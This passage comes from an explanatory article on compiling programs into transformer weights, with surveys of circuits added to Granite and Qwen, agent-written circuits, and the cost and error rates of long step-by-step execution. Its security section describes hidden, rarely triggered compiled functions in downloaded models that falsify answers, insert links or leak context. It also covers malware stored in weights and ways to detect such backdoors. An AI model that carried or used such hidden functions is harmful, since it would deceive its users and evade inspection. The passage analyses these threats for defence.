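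"Compiled" has two meanings here. A special compiler produced the weights, which contain the interpreter, while an ordinary compiler translated the Sudoku solver into the WebAssembly code in the prompt. Tzamos proposes putting such programs into the weights too, as a future step.

#### An independent reconstruction

The blog austegard.com also complained that Percepta's post contained "no code and no weights", so readers had to trust its claims. Percepta has since published software that outsiders can run, which largely resolves this complaint. *MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm*, a version for Apple's machine-learning software, includes a test that compares the port with the original on several example programs.

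Before writing the complaint, the blog's owner, a software architect, had an AI agent rebuild the machine from the post's description, which took a day and a half on a computer without a graphics card. The result has 12 kinds of instruction and 964 calculated weights, and uses the same two-number keys. It ran small programs, such as one for Fibonacci numbers and one that multiplies by repeated addition, and its logs matched those of a conventional interpreter token for token. On a log of 50,000 entries, the faster search was 35 times as fast as a full comparison. According to the blog, the search is faster even though all the points lie on the outline, because the gain comes from the scores having a single peak rather than from having fewer points to search.

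The reconstruction supports the basic design, but it is weaker evidence for Percepta's larger claims because it didn't include the full WebAssembly interpreter, the Sudoku solver or runs of millions of steps. The same AI agent wrote the code, the tests and the report, so nobody else had checked its work when the blog declared the claims validated.

### More instructions in fewer layers

In *Loom*, Turkcan (2026) returned to the looped design and used eight layers to support 22 kinds of instruction. (Turkcan counts ten layers in the SUBLEQ machine, although Giannou and colleagues give nine.) The program is again part of the input, and each pass executes one instruction. A compiler translates programs from a limited version of C.

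The 22 instructions share one circuit for subtraction. An early layer computes two numbers whose difference is the desired result. To add y to x, it computes x and −y. To copy a number, it computes that number and zero. Adding instructions therefore requires more neurons in that layer, but no more layers.

Turkcan also reduced subtraction from three layers to one. His method relies on the fact that, for any whole number t,

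ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t)

is 1 if t is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Two neurons can thus answer a yes-or-no question about a number. To find one binary digit of a difference, the network takes both numbers from that digit onwards and subtracts one from the other, which gives D. If P is the value of the digit's place, it then asks three questions: is D at least −P, is D at most −1, and is D at least P? The digit is 1 if two of the answers are yes, and 0 if only one is.

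In the earlier example of 5 − 3, or 0101 − 0011, the digits from the twos place rightward are 01 and 11, or 1 and 3, so D = −2 and P = 2. The first two answers are yes and the third is no, so the twos digit is 1. From the fours place rightward, the digits are 101 and 011, or 5 and 3, so D = 2 and P = 4. Only the first answer is yes, so the fours digit is 0. Both digits match the correct result, 0010. The network computes all the digits at the same time, and Turkcan checked the circuit on every possible pair of 8-bit numbers.

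The standard version has 4.7 million weights, but 99.9% of them are zero and the rest take only 27 different values. It has room for 928 instructions and 64 numbers, each between −128 and 127. Other versions divide the space differently. One with 160 memory cells runs a Sudoku solver of 284 instructions. That program would need 1,085 instructions without the STORE instruction, which writes to an address the program has calculated.

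Turkcan's other demonstrations include the game Snake and a simple three-dimensional shooter. The machine passed all 111 tests, and its results matched those of a conventional interpreter running the same instructions on every program he tested. Its main drawback is that it is slow. One instruction takes about 10 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, and the shooter needs about 500 instructions for each update, so each update would take about five seconds. Turkcan wrote a faster engine that skips the zero weights, but for interactive programs he also offers the conventional interpreter, which doesn't use the transformer.

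A pass through Loom always takes the same amount of work, because its table has a fixed size. Percepta's log gets longer with every instruction, so its lookups slowly take more work, but its memory isn't limited to a fixed number of cells.

### How many tokens a computation takes

Running a program as text is practical only if each instruction takes few tokens. Percepta's interpreter needs at most five tokens per instruction because it imitates a modern computer, which can access any memory address directly. The Lag system that Gemini simulated can need nearly a million rule applications for one step of a Turing machine, even on a short tape.

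Theorists have studied how much of this overhead is avoidable. They usually describe the generated text as chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. Keeping the overhead low is difficult with fixed-precision numbers, since the construction by Qiu and colleagues needs more precise numbers for longer computations. Earlier fixed-precision designs treated the context window as a rotating queue, so simulating each step of a Turing machine took about as many tokens as the machine had cells in use.

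In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2026), Li and Wang reduced this to roughly s^c tokens per step, where s is the number of cells in use. Giving the transformer more layers and attention heads can make the exponent c as small as desired. With a million cells, and ignoring constant factors, each step takes a million tokens if c = 1, a thousand if c = 1/2, and about four if c = 1/10. The context window only needs to grow in proportion to s, so it doesn't have to hold the entire history of the computation.

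Like the theorem of Qiu and colleagues, this result is about weights that somebody could choose, so we can't use it to work out how many tokens an existing model would need.

### Purpose-built networks and deployed chatbots

All of these networks are purpose-built, so they show what the transformer and recurrent architectures permit, not what a deployed chatbot does. Percepta's interpreter can run a Sudoku solver but can't hold a conversation, because its weights contain only the interpreter. Giannou and colleagues speculate that trained language models might use similar internal routines, but they advise caution because their way of constructing weights "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained".

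The reconstruction on austegard.com included a small test of whether training would find such weights. Before turning to calculated weights, the AI agent spent five of its thirteen phases training a transformer on examples to execute programs. The network learned to fetch the right numbers from the stack and when to add them, but it couldn't add reliably, and at best it produced 39 perfect logs out of 50. Calculated weights fixed the problem immediately. The test shows that a network's design can allow an exact solution that training fails to find, though a larger network with more training might well have succeeded.

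To build such a machine inside someone else's service, an outsider would have to add exact circuits to a model while preserving its language ability, which is harder than building a network from scratch. The program would also run faster on a laptop, as with the universal Lag system.

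## Adding programs to an existing language model's weights

In late 2026, several researchers and programmers put exact programs into language models that could already hold a conversation. Some calculated the new weights with a compiler, and others had an AI system write them. Nearly all of this work appeared as preprints or code repositories, and most of the reported results come from the developers' own tests.

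### A calculator inside two language models

Sah added calculators to IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, which have about 3.7 and 4.2 billion weights. The calculators can only add, subtract and multiply whole numbers of up to six digits, and multiplication also limits the combined length of the two numbers. They don't read a program, although the paper's title refers to a CPU.

The circuit sits beside the language computation. Both models represent each token as a list of 2,560 numbers, which every layer updates. Sah made this list longer, by 1,140 numbers in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen, and the circuit does its work in the new part. In Granite it proceeds in three stages:

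1. The first 11 layers recognise an arithmetic problem and use additional attention heads to collect the digits from earlier tokens.
2. The next 19 layers calculate the result.
3. The last ten layers raise the probability of the tokens that spell out the answer. The circuit then switches off, and the language model continues the sentence.

#### Keeping the signals apart

No weights inside the layers connect the old numbers with the new ones, but both pass through the same normalisation step. This step divides each number z_i by the root mean square of the whole list:

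z_i → z_i / √((z_1² + … + z_D²)/D),

where D is the length of the list. Adding 1,140 zeros to Granite's list leaves the sum of squares unchanged but raises D from 2,560 to 3,700. The old numbers then come out √(3,700/2,560), or about 1.2, times as large as the language model expects. Sah multiplies them by √(2,560/3,700) to undo this. Without the correction, accuracy on a set of school science questions fell by 19 percentage points in Granite and 54 in Qwen.

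Normalisation also disturbs the circuit, which needs exact values. It multiplies them by a factor λ that depends on the text and can vary more than 250-fold. Sah therefore keeps one number in the circuit equal to 1 as a reference. Normalisation turns this number into λ and a stored value x into λx, so dividing λx by λ would recover x.

Transformer layers can't divide directly. They do have gated neurons, which apply a smooth relative of ReLU, SiLU(s) = s/(1 + e^(−s)), to one weighted sum and multiply the result by another. Sah uses the identity

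(12/π²) ∫ SiLU(−e^u·λ) · (−e^u·λx) du = x,

where u runs from −∞ to ∞. Changing λ only slides the curve under the integral sideways, so the area stays the same. A row of neurons, each with its own value of u, approximates this area by a sum. If the values are 0.55 apart, the spacing causes an error of less than seven millionths of x. When Sah used a single scale instead of a row, accuracy on arithmetic fell to 8.3% in Granite and 20.0% in Qwen.

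#### Accuracy, cost and ordinary ability

On 1,200 problems, the calculator raised Granite's accuracy from 15.7% to 97.1% and Qwen's from 47.3% to 99.5%. In a separate comparison, light fine-tuning on 12,800 examples raised Granite's accuracy only from 24.7% to 42.2% and lowered Qwen's from 73.7% to 61.7%.

These scores count an answer as correct if it starts with the right whole number. Granite sometimes added a decimal point and more digits after the circuit had switched off, and it scores 90.75% under a stricter count. Rounding caused a few other errors, which disappeared when the circuit used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

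The overhead depends on how the circuit is stored. The simplest way is to enlarge all the model's weight tables and fill the unused space with zeros. Sah also wrote software that keeps the circuit separate and skips the zeros. The table lists the figures for Granite.

| | Original | Padded with zeros | Circuit kept separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3.66 billion | 7.23 billion | 3.66 billion + 1.33 million |
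| Operations per token | 6.86 billion | 13.80 billion | 6.863 billion |
| Graphics memory | 6.83 GiB | 13.55 GiB | 7.89 GiB |
| Time to read 2,048 tokens | 95.6 ms | 347.5 ms | 130.1 ms |

When the circuit is kept separate, it adds almost no arithmetic, but the model still takes 36% longer to process an input text. A likely reason is that graphics processors handle many small operations less efficiently than a few large ones.

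The models' other abilities barely changed. Over 4,392 questions on mathematics, science, logic and other subjects, accuracy went from 56.5% to 56.9% in Granite and from 66.1% to 66.4% in Qwen. The circuits also produced no output on any of the 11,134 test inputs outside their task.

An earlier version did lower Granite's accuracy on 60 word problems, from 68.3% to 36.7%. It wrote answers one digit at a time, while Granite's usual tokens hold up to three digits. In 18 of the 19 problems that Granite newly got wrong, the circuit had calculated correctly, but the language model misread or mishandled the unfamiliar single digits. Writing the digits in Granite's usual groups fixed the problem.

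Sah is an independent researcher and the paper's only author. The paper states that the scripts that check its constants and rounding don't replace people checking the proofs line by line.

### A processor and a story generator inside Qwen

Other programmers added whole layers in front of the language model instead of widening it. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes four such projects. Qwenputer adds a 32-bit processor to Qwen3.5-4B, and QwenPU extends it with a unit that handles several numbers at once. qwenGPU adds a processor with parallel lanes to the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, and qwenFS adds a file system.

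QwenPU can run any neural network that fits into its memory, such as a tiny language model with 260,000 weights that writes children's stories. The small model runs as an ordinary C program on the processor in the weights, which makes it extremely slow. The host has to process about 25,000 tokens for each letter of the story.

Chawla and Dhiman avoided this by compiling a story generator directly into the weights, without a processor in between. Their host, Qwen3.5-0.8B, uses a number format that represents every whole number from −256 to 256 exactly, but not every one outside that range, so they trained the generator from the start to use small whole numbers. Each of its hidden neurons sums its inputs to get z and outputs 1 if z reaches a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU neurons in the host can compute this exactly, as in Turkcan's subtraction circuit.

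The generator uses 40 new layers placed before Qwen's original 24. While generating a story, it switches off the contribution of Qwen's layers and produces one character per host token. Ordinary text passes through the new layers unchanged.

The compiled generator matched the original in test runs of 300 characters, and Qwen continued 15 of 16 ordinary prompts exactly as before. However, the model file grew to 18.1 GB, while 0.8 billion weights at two bytes each normally take about 1.6 GB. The generator is also worse at predicting text than the tiny model on QwenPU, and the characters in its stories become inconsistent within a few sentences.

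The choice is between a processor that runs many programs very slowly and a circuit that runs one program fast. Chawla and Dhiman acknowledge that a separate small model on the same computer may need fewer resources than either. They provide their code only on request.

### An AI agent as the programmer

Designing these circuits by hand takes expertise, but AI systems can now do some of it. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) gave the task to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent could inspect the weights of two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-3-1B, and test its designs with ordinary numerical software. It could run the model itself only 50 times, with up to 512 prompts each time, and was not allowed to train it.

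The agent added attention heads and neurons to existing layers, nearly always behind a gate that outputs zero unless the prompt has the expected form. One of its addition circuits works like this:

1. It checks that the word "Reply", from the instruction to reply with only the final number, is in the expected place.
2. It measures how many digits the two numbers have.
3. For each column of the answer, it fetches the matching digit of each number.
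4. It examines a limited window of neighbouring columns to work out whether a carry arrives.
5. It adds the two digits and the carry, then raises the probability of the resulting digit.

The circuit isn't exact for every input because the window in step 4 is limited. A carry passes through any column whose digits add to 9, so a run of five to eight such columns can take it beyond the window. Random numbers rarely contain such a run, and all ten addition circuits scored 100% on sums of up to 30 digits.

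With multiplication circuits added, both models scored 100% on long numbers, up to 20 digits, that the original models couldn't multiply. The agent could test the circuits only on numbers of up to six digits. Fine-tuning with a comparable number of examples scored at most 2.1% on the same lengths.

Rivadeneira Quintero also combined several circuits in one model and tested it on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score rose from 19.95 to 41.05, higher than the score of about 35 for a related model with 7 billion weights. The entire gain came from the six of 24 tasks for which the agent had written circuits. For four of these, the agent's manual already described a design that had worked in earlier sessions, and for the other two it described only what the circuit should compute.

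Five of the 50 sessions for these tasks and multiplication produced no usable circuit, and four of the 45 finished circuits had measurable side effects. Rewording the problems reduced accuracy to 76.8% in the worst case. On a laptop's graphics processor, three of five multiplication circuits failed on an example they had solved on the original hardware.

Before testing, Rivadeneira Quintero fixed the test sets and success criteria and published digital fingerprints of the files, so nobody can change them unnoticed. The code and test sets will become public only after peer-reviewed publication, so outsiders can't yet repeat the experiment.

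#### A wider test

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gives AI agents 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing or writing weights. Scores range from 0 to 1 and combine success with penalties for damaging other abilities, making large edits and using a lot of compute. The table shows the two strongest agents.

| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what a network does | 0.744 | 0.928 |
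| Repair a network | 0.404 | 0.571 (9 of 13 tasks) |
| Recognise impossible repairs | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Write a network from scratch | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Shrink a network without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

The agents were good at writing small game-playing networks but poor at repairing language models. Opus 5.5 did no better than guessing on impossible repairs. All scores are lower bounds, because an automatic audit gives zero to any run it flags as possible cheating, and no person has reviewed those runs yet.

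The repair scores seem to conflict with Rivadeneira Quintero's results, but the tasks were different. His agent added new parts to perform a fully specified calculation, and it had a manual based on earlier attempts. The agents in WeightBench had to find and correct faults in weights that training had produced.

### Ordinary code still does better

Interest in this work started with an MIT experiment in early November 2026. The researchers reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could write all the weights of a small game-playing network in a single reply, without running any code. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiment over three days at the Alan Turing Institute in London (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026).

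For the game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, Astra had to supply 20,486 weights. Its three networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 for the MIT network. Astra also wrote networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that the team had invented. These networks averaged 515, so Astra can't simply have recalled a published network. Goworek and colleagues report that others have also reproduced the MIT results. The basic finding is therefore better checked than the circuits added to language models, although AI models wrote most of the replication's code and nobody has independently reviewed it.

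The team also asked each model to write its strategy as a Python program. Every model's programs scored higher than its networks. Astra's networks scored half to two-thirds as high as its programs, while Claude Opus 5, a slightly older model, scored 580 at Breakout with a program and about 31 with a network.

The networks were also translated programs. Two AI models converted Astra's Breakout network back into Python by studying its weights, without running it. Both Python versions chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. The network predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, ignoring the bricks.

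Recognising handwritten digits is hard to do with simple rules, and the networks Astra wrote for this task averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82.0%, and training a network of the same design gave 96.7%.

Someone who can run ordinary code therefore has little reason to put a program into weights. The method could be more useful to an attacker whose code the target would refuse to run.

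### A hidden function in a downloaded model

A company might block all unapproved software on its servers but still run language models downloaded from the internet. If one of these models contained a compiled function that its description didn't mention, the function would run whenever the model did. The computer would run it as part of the same multiplications and additions as everything else in the model.

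Sah argues that ordinary tests can't reliably detect such a function. The calculators had no measurable effect outside their task, so a tester would have to happen on the right kind of input to notice them. A malicious function could be triggered only by a much rarer input. Sah's evidence comes from harmless arithmetic, but the reasoning doesn't depend on what the function computes.

#### What it could reach

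A compiled function receives the text in the context window and can change the probabilities of the next token, but it can't open a file or a network connection. It could falsify a number, insert a harmful link or repeat confidential text from earlier in the conversation. In an agent, it could also misuse the tools that act on the model's output.

Adding programs to an existing language model's weights would be a poor way to steal computing, because the attacker would have to send problems to the company's copy of the model and read its answers. That is impossible if only employees can use it.

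Backdoors planted through poisoned training data can also falsify answers or insert links. A compiled function has the advantage of calculating precisely without training examples, but it is probably easier to notice.

#### Signs of a compiled function

Astra's Breakout network used only 815 of its 20,486 weights, some as large as 1,000. A trained network of the same design used nearly all of its weights, and none was larger than 9. Sah recommends checking language models for similar irregularities, such as blocks of weights that are mostly zero and unconnected to the rest, extreme constants, or lists of numbers longer than those in the official model.

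The circuits published so far would fail such an inspection. Sah's version of Granite has lists of 3,700 numbers instead of 2,560, and Chawla and Dhiman's model file is about eleven times its normal size. Sah also tried to fit the calculator into Granite's original width. The arithmetic still worked 97.5% of the time, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 14 to 1,743, which any user would notice immediately. Comparing sizes only helps if the download claims to be a copy of a known model, because a new model has no official version to compare it with.

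Common changes to a model might also destroy a hidden function by accident. Sah's circuits failed when their weights were rounded to 8 or 4 bits, a standard way to save memory. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports that a network written by a language model for an unfamiliar game lost most of its success after a single standard training update. Circuits inside a large language model may react differently to further training.

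Another obstacle for the agent-written circuits of Rivadeneira Quintero is that they need a special model file containing Python code, which the user must allow to run. A company that forbids such code couldn't load them, whereas the story generator in Qwen uses only layer types that the host already has.

#### Searching the weights for hidden behaviour

Goworek and colleagues tested whether an AI system, Astra, could identify a tampered language model from its weights alone. They gave Astra the weights of two small models as plain text, with no way to run code. One model had been trained to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared.

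Astra identified the tampered model in all ten runs when the poisoned examples were mixed in throughout training. When they were added only at the end, it was right in seven of ten runs, which could be luck. The team then used adapters, small sets of additional weights that change a model's behaviour. In 23 of 32 cases, Astra picked out the adapter that made a model lie or run a scam. When the harmful behaviour appeared only after a keyword, it was right in 13 of 32 cases at one setting and 17 of 32 at another, about the same as guessing. It never found a keyword or worked out what the hidden behaviour was.

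Training had produced all of these behaviours, so the experiment doesn't show how well Astra would find a compiled function. More encouragingly, AI models translated the Breakout network perfectly back into Python, and succeeded even when given no information about the game. However, that network was small and contained only the program they had to find. Someone inspecting a language model would have to find a small circuit among billions of weights without knowing whether there was one.

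### Malware stored as data in the weights

Weights can also hide ordinary malware. Briland Hitaj of the research institute SRI and his co-authors demonstrated this with a system they called MaleficNet. According to SRI's *A new security threat to AI models*, the altered networks performed their normal tasks as well as before or nearly so, and the malware scanners and statistical tests that the team tried didn't detect the malware. Antivirus software had easily found malware hidden in weights in earlier attempts.

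MaleficNet hides malware in a network's weights. Running the network doesn't run the malware, because the processor only multiplies and adds the weights and never executes them as instructions. Other software on the computer must extract the malware and start it. That software could be a tampered model loader or code packaged with the model file.

Once started, the malware can do anything that other programs with the same permissions can do, including deleting files and contacting the attacker, so it could do far more harm than a compiled function. It is also easier to block, because it can't run until outside code extracts it, whereas a compiled function needs only the model itself to run.

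## How reliably and at what cost a language model executes a program

A language model can be universal in theory and still fail at nearly every long program, because one wrong step can ruin all the steps after it. Even a run without errors may use far more computing resources than the same computation on an ordinary processor.

### How errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent and the model never corrects itself, then n steps all succeed with probability p^n. At p = 0.999, a thousand steps succeed about 37% of the time and ten thousand steps about 0.005% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for the number of steps H that a model can complete with a chosen success rate s:

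H = ln(s)/ln(p).

For an even chance of finishing without an error (s = 1/2), the maximum program length H is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. An improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% would be hard to detect in a test of single steps, but it makes H ten times as long. An even chance of completing a million steps requires an error rate of about 7 in 10 million per step.

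Schuurmans and colleagues reported that Gemini had a perfect score on the universal Lag system, with 2,027 successes in a row. If errors are random, that result is still compatible with an error rate of about 0.15%. At that rate, a run has an even chance of failing within about 470 steps.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length while the rules stay the same.

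In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. The models couldn't use tools, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

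Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. The models then only had to follow the given steps, as in running a program, but they still failed at about the same problem size.

A constant error rate per move would produce a similarly sudden collapse. If 1% of moves were wrong, a model would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8% and ten disks 0.003%. A constant rate can't fully explain the results, though, because Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

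*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that the test partly measured how long an answer a model would write. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to list the moves for only about twelve disks, and in another person's replication a model cut its list short and wrote that this was to avoid a long answer. Lawsen also noted that many of the River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, had no solution. When he asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials.

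Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the unsolvable puzzles and the largest towers. Lawsen's argument about length doesn't explain the failures at eight disks, since 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens and the first mistake comes much earlier. Random choice of tokens doesn't explain them either, since DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks with the temperature at zero but solved 18.2% of these puzzles with ordinary sampling.

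Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length argument in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position it had reached. It still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. Yet Gemini reliably solved River Crossing puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine whether a model succeeds.

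Lawsen's small experiment may be the most useful result of the dispute for someone who wants a computation done. Models could write a program that lists 32,767 moves, even though they couldn't reliably list 255 themselves.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a simpler test of execution that requires no planning and no recall from training. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns common five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

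Without intermediate reasoning, nearly all the models got the first step right. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total less than half of the time. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, so p was not constant.

To find out why, the researchers replaced a chosen share of the model's earlier totals in the conversation history with wrong ones. The more wrong totals the history contained, the more new mistakes the model made at turn 100. This happened even with models of more than 200 billion weights, which were nearly perfect at that turn when the history was correct. One mistake makes others more likely, so p^n is too optimistic when p is the accuracy of the first step. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer.

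In another experiment, the researchers gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all four. GPT-5's score corresponds to roughly one uncorrected error in 10,000 additions, a rate about 150 times too high for an even chance of completing a million steps without error. Addition is also easier than many programs, because a model can split the list and add up subtotals in any order, while many programs have steps that each need the result of the one before.

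### A million steps with voting

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without special training in reasoning, and corrected its errors after every move:

1. Software sends the model a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
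2. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position.
3. The software discards the reply if it has the wrong format or is longer than 750 tokens.
4. The software repeats the request until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then uses the winning position for the next move.

Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. If the winner has to be k votes ahead, the right answer wins with probability

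1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.999, about the accuracy of the model's shorter replies, requiring a lead of one vote gives practically no chance of finishing the puzzle. A lead of two gives a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer programs need only slightly more votes per step.

Sinha and colleagues had found that majority voting hardly increased the number of steps a model could execute, probably because they voted on the total of a whole list instead of on each addition. When an answer covers many steps, most answers contain a mistake, so few votes go to the right one. Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that at a 1% error rate per step, voting on blocks of 1,000 steps would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on single steps.

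Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. If its most common answer to a step is wrong, extra votes make that answer more likely to win. A few steps were unusually difficult, including one that took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long or badly formatted replies reduced how often the first two votes on a step were both wrong.

The run shows that an unreliable model can execute a long program reliably with help from a prompt and software. The prompt supplied the strategy, and the software divided the task into steps, passed the puzzle's position from each step to the next and counted the votes. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code could solve the puzzle, and chose it only to test long execution.

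### Results from 2026

No published test seems to measure how many steps the strongest models of late 2026 can execute without tools. The newer studies mostly use older or specialised models, and they help explain why long runs fail.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025, compute MD5, a 128-bit fingerprint of a text. For a short text, MD5 mixes four 32-bit numbers over 64 rounds. Tools did the arithmetic exactly, so the model only had to call the right tool with the right numbers 196 times in a row.

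With one provider, 34 of 105 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those fingerprints were correct, so 20% of all runs succeeded. The 71 runs that produced none include some that the researchers aborted during development, and the counts are not final. With a second provider, none of 73 runs succeeded. Pai and Xian note that these services don't always give identical answers, even at temperature zero.

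In a harder version, a second copy of the model replaced the tools, and each arithmetic result was the majority of three answers. The two copies could still produce a correct fingerprint, though the paper gives no success rate. Most failures occurred because the model lost track of the numbers or the order of the steps. In seven runs, it skipped from round 39 to round 48. Correcting all the arithmetic didn't fix runs with these mistakes. Without its own earlier reasoning in the context window, the model usually failed within the first 24 calls.

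*Debugging code world models* (2026) points to a similar weakness in a model that predicts how a program's state changes. The model had to track the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements, and its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. When given the correct command at every step, it was still 90% accurate after 128 steps. So it could apply the commands but often wrote down the wrong one. *LEAD* (2026) also found that accuracy fell quickly as the number of steps grew when models had the strategy but no tools, and concluded that stable execution requires dividing the task into parts.

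These results favour keeping the program outside the model and sending the model one instruction at a time. The software around the model would then handle most of the program's execution, as in Schuurmans's 2023 experiment.

The closest evidence on current models comes from *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests whether models can build working 3D scenes in code. In one task, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high with 13 stages as with few. Its score fell least when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent. This is only weak evidence about execution, because building a scene also requires design.

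### What one step costs

To generate a token, a language model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active weight. In gpt-oss-120b, about 5 billion of the 117 billion weights are active for each token, so generating one takes about 10 billion operations. An ordinary processor adds two numbers with a single instruction.

One simulated instruction usually takes several tokens. Proofs that go through Turing machines can need about t² tokens for a program of t steps, or a trillion tokens for a million steps, because the head must move along the tape to reach each memory cell. In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) instead designed transformers that imitate a computer with direct access to any memory address. If the computer's numbers have w bits, each instruction takes a number of tokens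 proportional to w, or to w² if the program also multiplies or divides. They point out that such a design needs at least about w tokens per instruction, since it has to write the numbers down.

Percepta's purpose-built interpreter needs at most five tokens per instruction, with each token holding several bits. If a commercial model could match that and never made a mistake, the comparison for a program of a million instructions would be as follows.

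| | Language model | Ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 5 million tokens, or about 50 quadrillion operations | 1 million instructions |
| Speed | 100 tokens per second | 3 billion instructions per second |
| Time | about 14 hours | about 0.3 milliseconds |
| Rate | $10 per million tokens | $0.11 per hour |
| Price | $50 | about $0.00000001 |

The speeds and the token price are assumed round numbers, and the hourly rate is the lowest of the 2021 hosting prices mentioned earlier. With these figures, the language model costs about five billion times as much. If the token price were a hundred times lower, it would still cost about 50 million times as much.

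Correcting errors adds to the price. Meyerson and colleagues estimate the total cost as

c·s·k/(v(2p − 1)),

where c is the cost of one reply, s is the number of steps and v is the share of replies that pass the format and length checks. With p = 0.999 and a lead of three votes, the total is about three times the cost of asking once per step.

Each reply in the puzzle run had to list the positions of 20 disks, which takes at least 20 tokens. With three replies for each of the million moves, the replies total more than 60 million tokens and cost over $600 at the assumed price, not counting the prompts. A laptop can generate the same moves in a fraction of a second.

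### What is worth stealing

The economical way to get a computation from a language model is to have it write a program and run that program elsewhere. At $10 per million tokens, the 5,000 tokens for Lawsen's 15-disk program would cost five cents, and the program could run any number of times.

Code is also more accurate. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of solving 1,200 tasks based on structured records. When a Qwen and a Gemma model answered from a compressed internal summary of the records, they were right 91.08% and 99.25% of the time, respectively. When they wrote a Python program for each task and a computer ran it, both scored 100%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the programs could use the full records and took hundreds of tokens or more to write, while a direct answer took about two.

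An attacker therefore has little reason to steal access to a language model to run ordinary code on it. Stealing access to have the model write code makes more sense, because writing a program takes skill that the model acquired in training.

Nobody knows a short list of exact rules for reading distorted letters in a picture or writing a convincing message in another language, so the billions of operations behind each token are not wasted for these tasks. The main things worth stealing from a hosted model are this learned skill with language, images and code, and the expensive hardware needed to use it.

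Even a learned skill isn't worth stealing if a small free model has enough of it, as with the surname and digit classifiers in the hijacking experiments. Larger models are harder to replace. Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b, but its weights alone take up roughly 60 GB of memory at about 4.25 bits per weight.

### Exceptions

Free access removes the price but not the delay, the errors or the computation needed to send the work. That computation made parasitic computing useless on the Notre Dame team's web servers. A computer needs many thousands of instructions to send an encrypted web request and process the reply, and in that time it could have done the 2,176 additions that GPT-5 managed in 2025. Free tokens would make ordinary code worth running on a model only if one short request started a very long and reliable computation, which no measurement has shown so far.

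Concealment is a better reason to run a program on a language model. An attacker might want to keep some of a malicious program's decision-making out of its code, so that investigators who find the program can't see how it chooses its targets. This may take only a few dozen steps, so the price and error rate would be tolerable. But the instructions then pass through the model operator's servers, where the operator may record them.

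Some computers also allow a language model but block unapproved software. Someone with access only to a company's chat assistant could ask it to work through a short algorithm in text. They could usually do the same calculation on their own phone, so the assistant would be useful mainly if the data couldn't leave the building, or if its answers went directly into another system. If the assistant has a tool for running code, they could use that instead and avoid the model's errors.

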